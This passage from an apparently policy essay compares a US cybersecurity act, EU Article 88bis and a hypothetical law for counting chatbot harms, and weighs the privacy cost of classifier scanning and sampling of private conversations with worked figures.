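| Minimisation | Remove personal details known to be unrelated | The GDPR's general duty | Each firm counts, and the text stays where it is |
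| Bar on other uses | No regulation of lawful activity; listed crimes allowed | Only the GDPR's purpose limitation | No training, marketing, discipline or lawsuits |
| Protection for the discloser | Immunity from lawsuits and antitrust claims | None | No liability for breach of contract or secrecy |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it | None | A fixed date, with error rates published first |

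The extended cybersecurity act does well on nearly every part. It would be most useful against attacks spread across several customers, which the customer-held monitors may miss. However, its purpose is cybersecurity, so adding more kinds of attack would not cover bad advice to a person in debt. To cover that, Congress would have to add a different kind of harm, and the act's broad permission to scan would be alarming if it applied to any harm a chatbot might cause.

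Article 88bis has the opposite weakness. Its purpose is wide enough to cover the debt-advice case, but it lacks almost all the other parts. It would not protect the firm if a bank sued over a leaked settlement offer, and it names no trusted recipient.

The hypothetical law would have to specify whether counting is voluntary. A provider has commercial reasons to hide its model's failure rate, and a deployer gains little by reporting harm in its own product. If the law only permitted counting, the firms that took part would probably be those with the least to hide. EU medicines law avoids this problem by making reports compulsory. A similar duty might require the provider to supply a tested classifier and the deployers to run it. Firms that keep no conversations could run it as each conversation ends and store only the result.

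In the EU, the law would also need to state that the work serves a substantial public interest and set out safeguards for sensitive data. Otherwise the firm would still have no exception for health details about its clients and their families. The law would also need to state that the duty to report overrides confidentiality clauses.

### The objection that it would license mass reading

In the hypothetical, even a law limited to counts would require software to read all 20 million private conversations each month to find 800 harmful ones. People may dislike a machine reading their messages as much as a person doing so, and under the GDPR both are processing. Opponents can also point out that once every firm runs a classifier, lawmakers could search for other things, such as benefit fraud or illegal immigration, just by adding a category.

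Supporters can reply that a random sample would be enough. The classifier that wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 10,000 would produce about 360 alerts in a normal month from a 15% sample of the 400 deployers' traffic, and 420 after the update. The increase is just over three standard deviations, and the software would not read the other 17 million conversations. Counting alerts would also not show any client's words to anyone outside the firm.

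Sampling works less well for a fault that affects only a few deployers. If the update harmed only the clients of the 20 firms that serve people in financial trouble, alerts from a full scan of their conversations would rise from 120 to 140, which is less than two standard deviations. The rise would be even harder to detect in a sample. To detect the fault, those firms would need a more accurate classifier or several months of counts.

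Neither counts nor small random samples will find a harm that nobody has thought of. If a harm appears in 4 of every 100,000 conversations, someone would have to read about 75,000 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At two minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, nearly all of it spent reading the private conversations of people who had not been harmed.

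An assessor who can guess who is at risk, without knowing what is going wrong, could manage with far fewer conversations. Suppose that one conversation in 200, or 100,000 a month, involves someone in distress, and that a classifier can identify them. The 800 harmful conversations would then make up 0.8% of that group. Reviewers at the firms would need to read only about 375 conversations from the group in total for the same 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful case, and would see three on average.

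The privacy risk is that software would have to label 100,000 conversations as coming from distressed people, and those labels may be health data. The firms could reduce the risk by drawing the sample automatically and deleting the labels immediately, but they would still be choosing vulnerable clients' messages for strangers on their staff to read. Asking clients for consent at the start of a chat would be fairer to them, and since the sample needs only 375 conversations, most of the 400 firms would need just one willing client a month.

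This weakens the objection to a law that permits counting and a little local reading, but not to one that lets text leave the firm. The risk that lawmakers will later widen the law's purpose is harder to address. An expiry date helps only if they are prepared to let the law lapse. The EU's exception for scanning messages was supposed to last three years, but it had already lasted more than four when the committee voted against extending it again.
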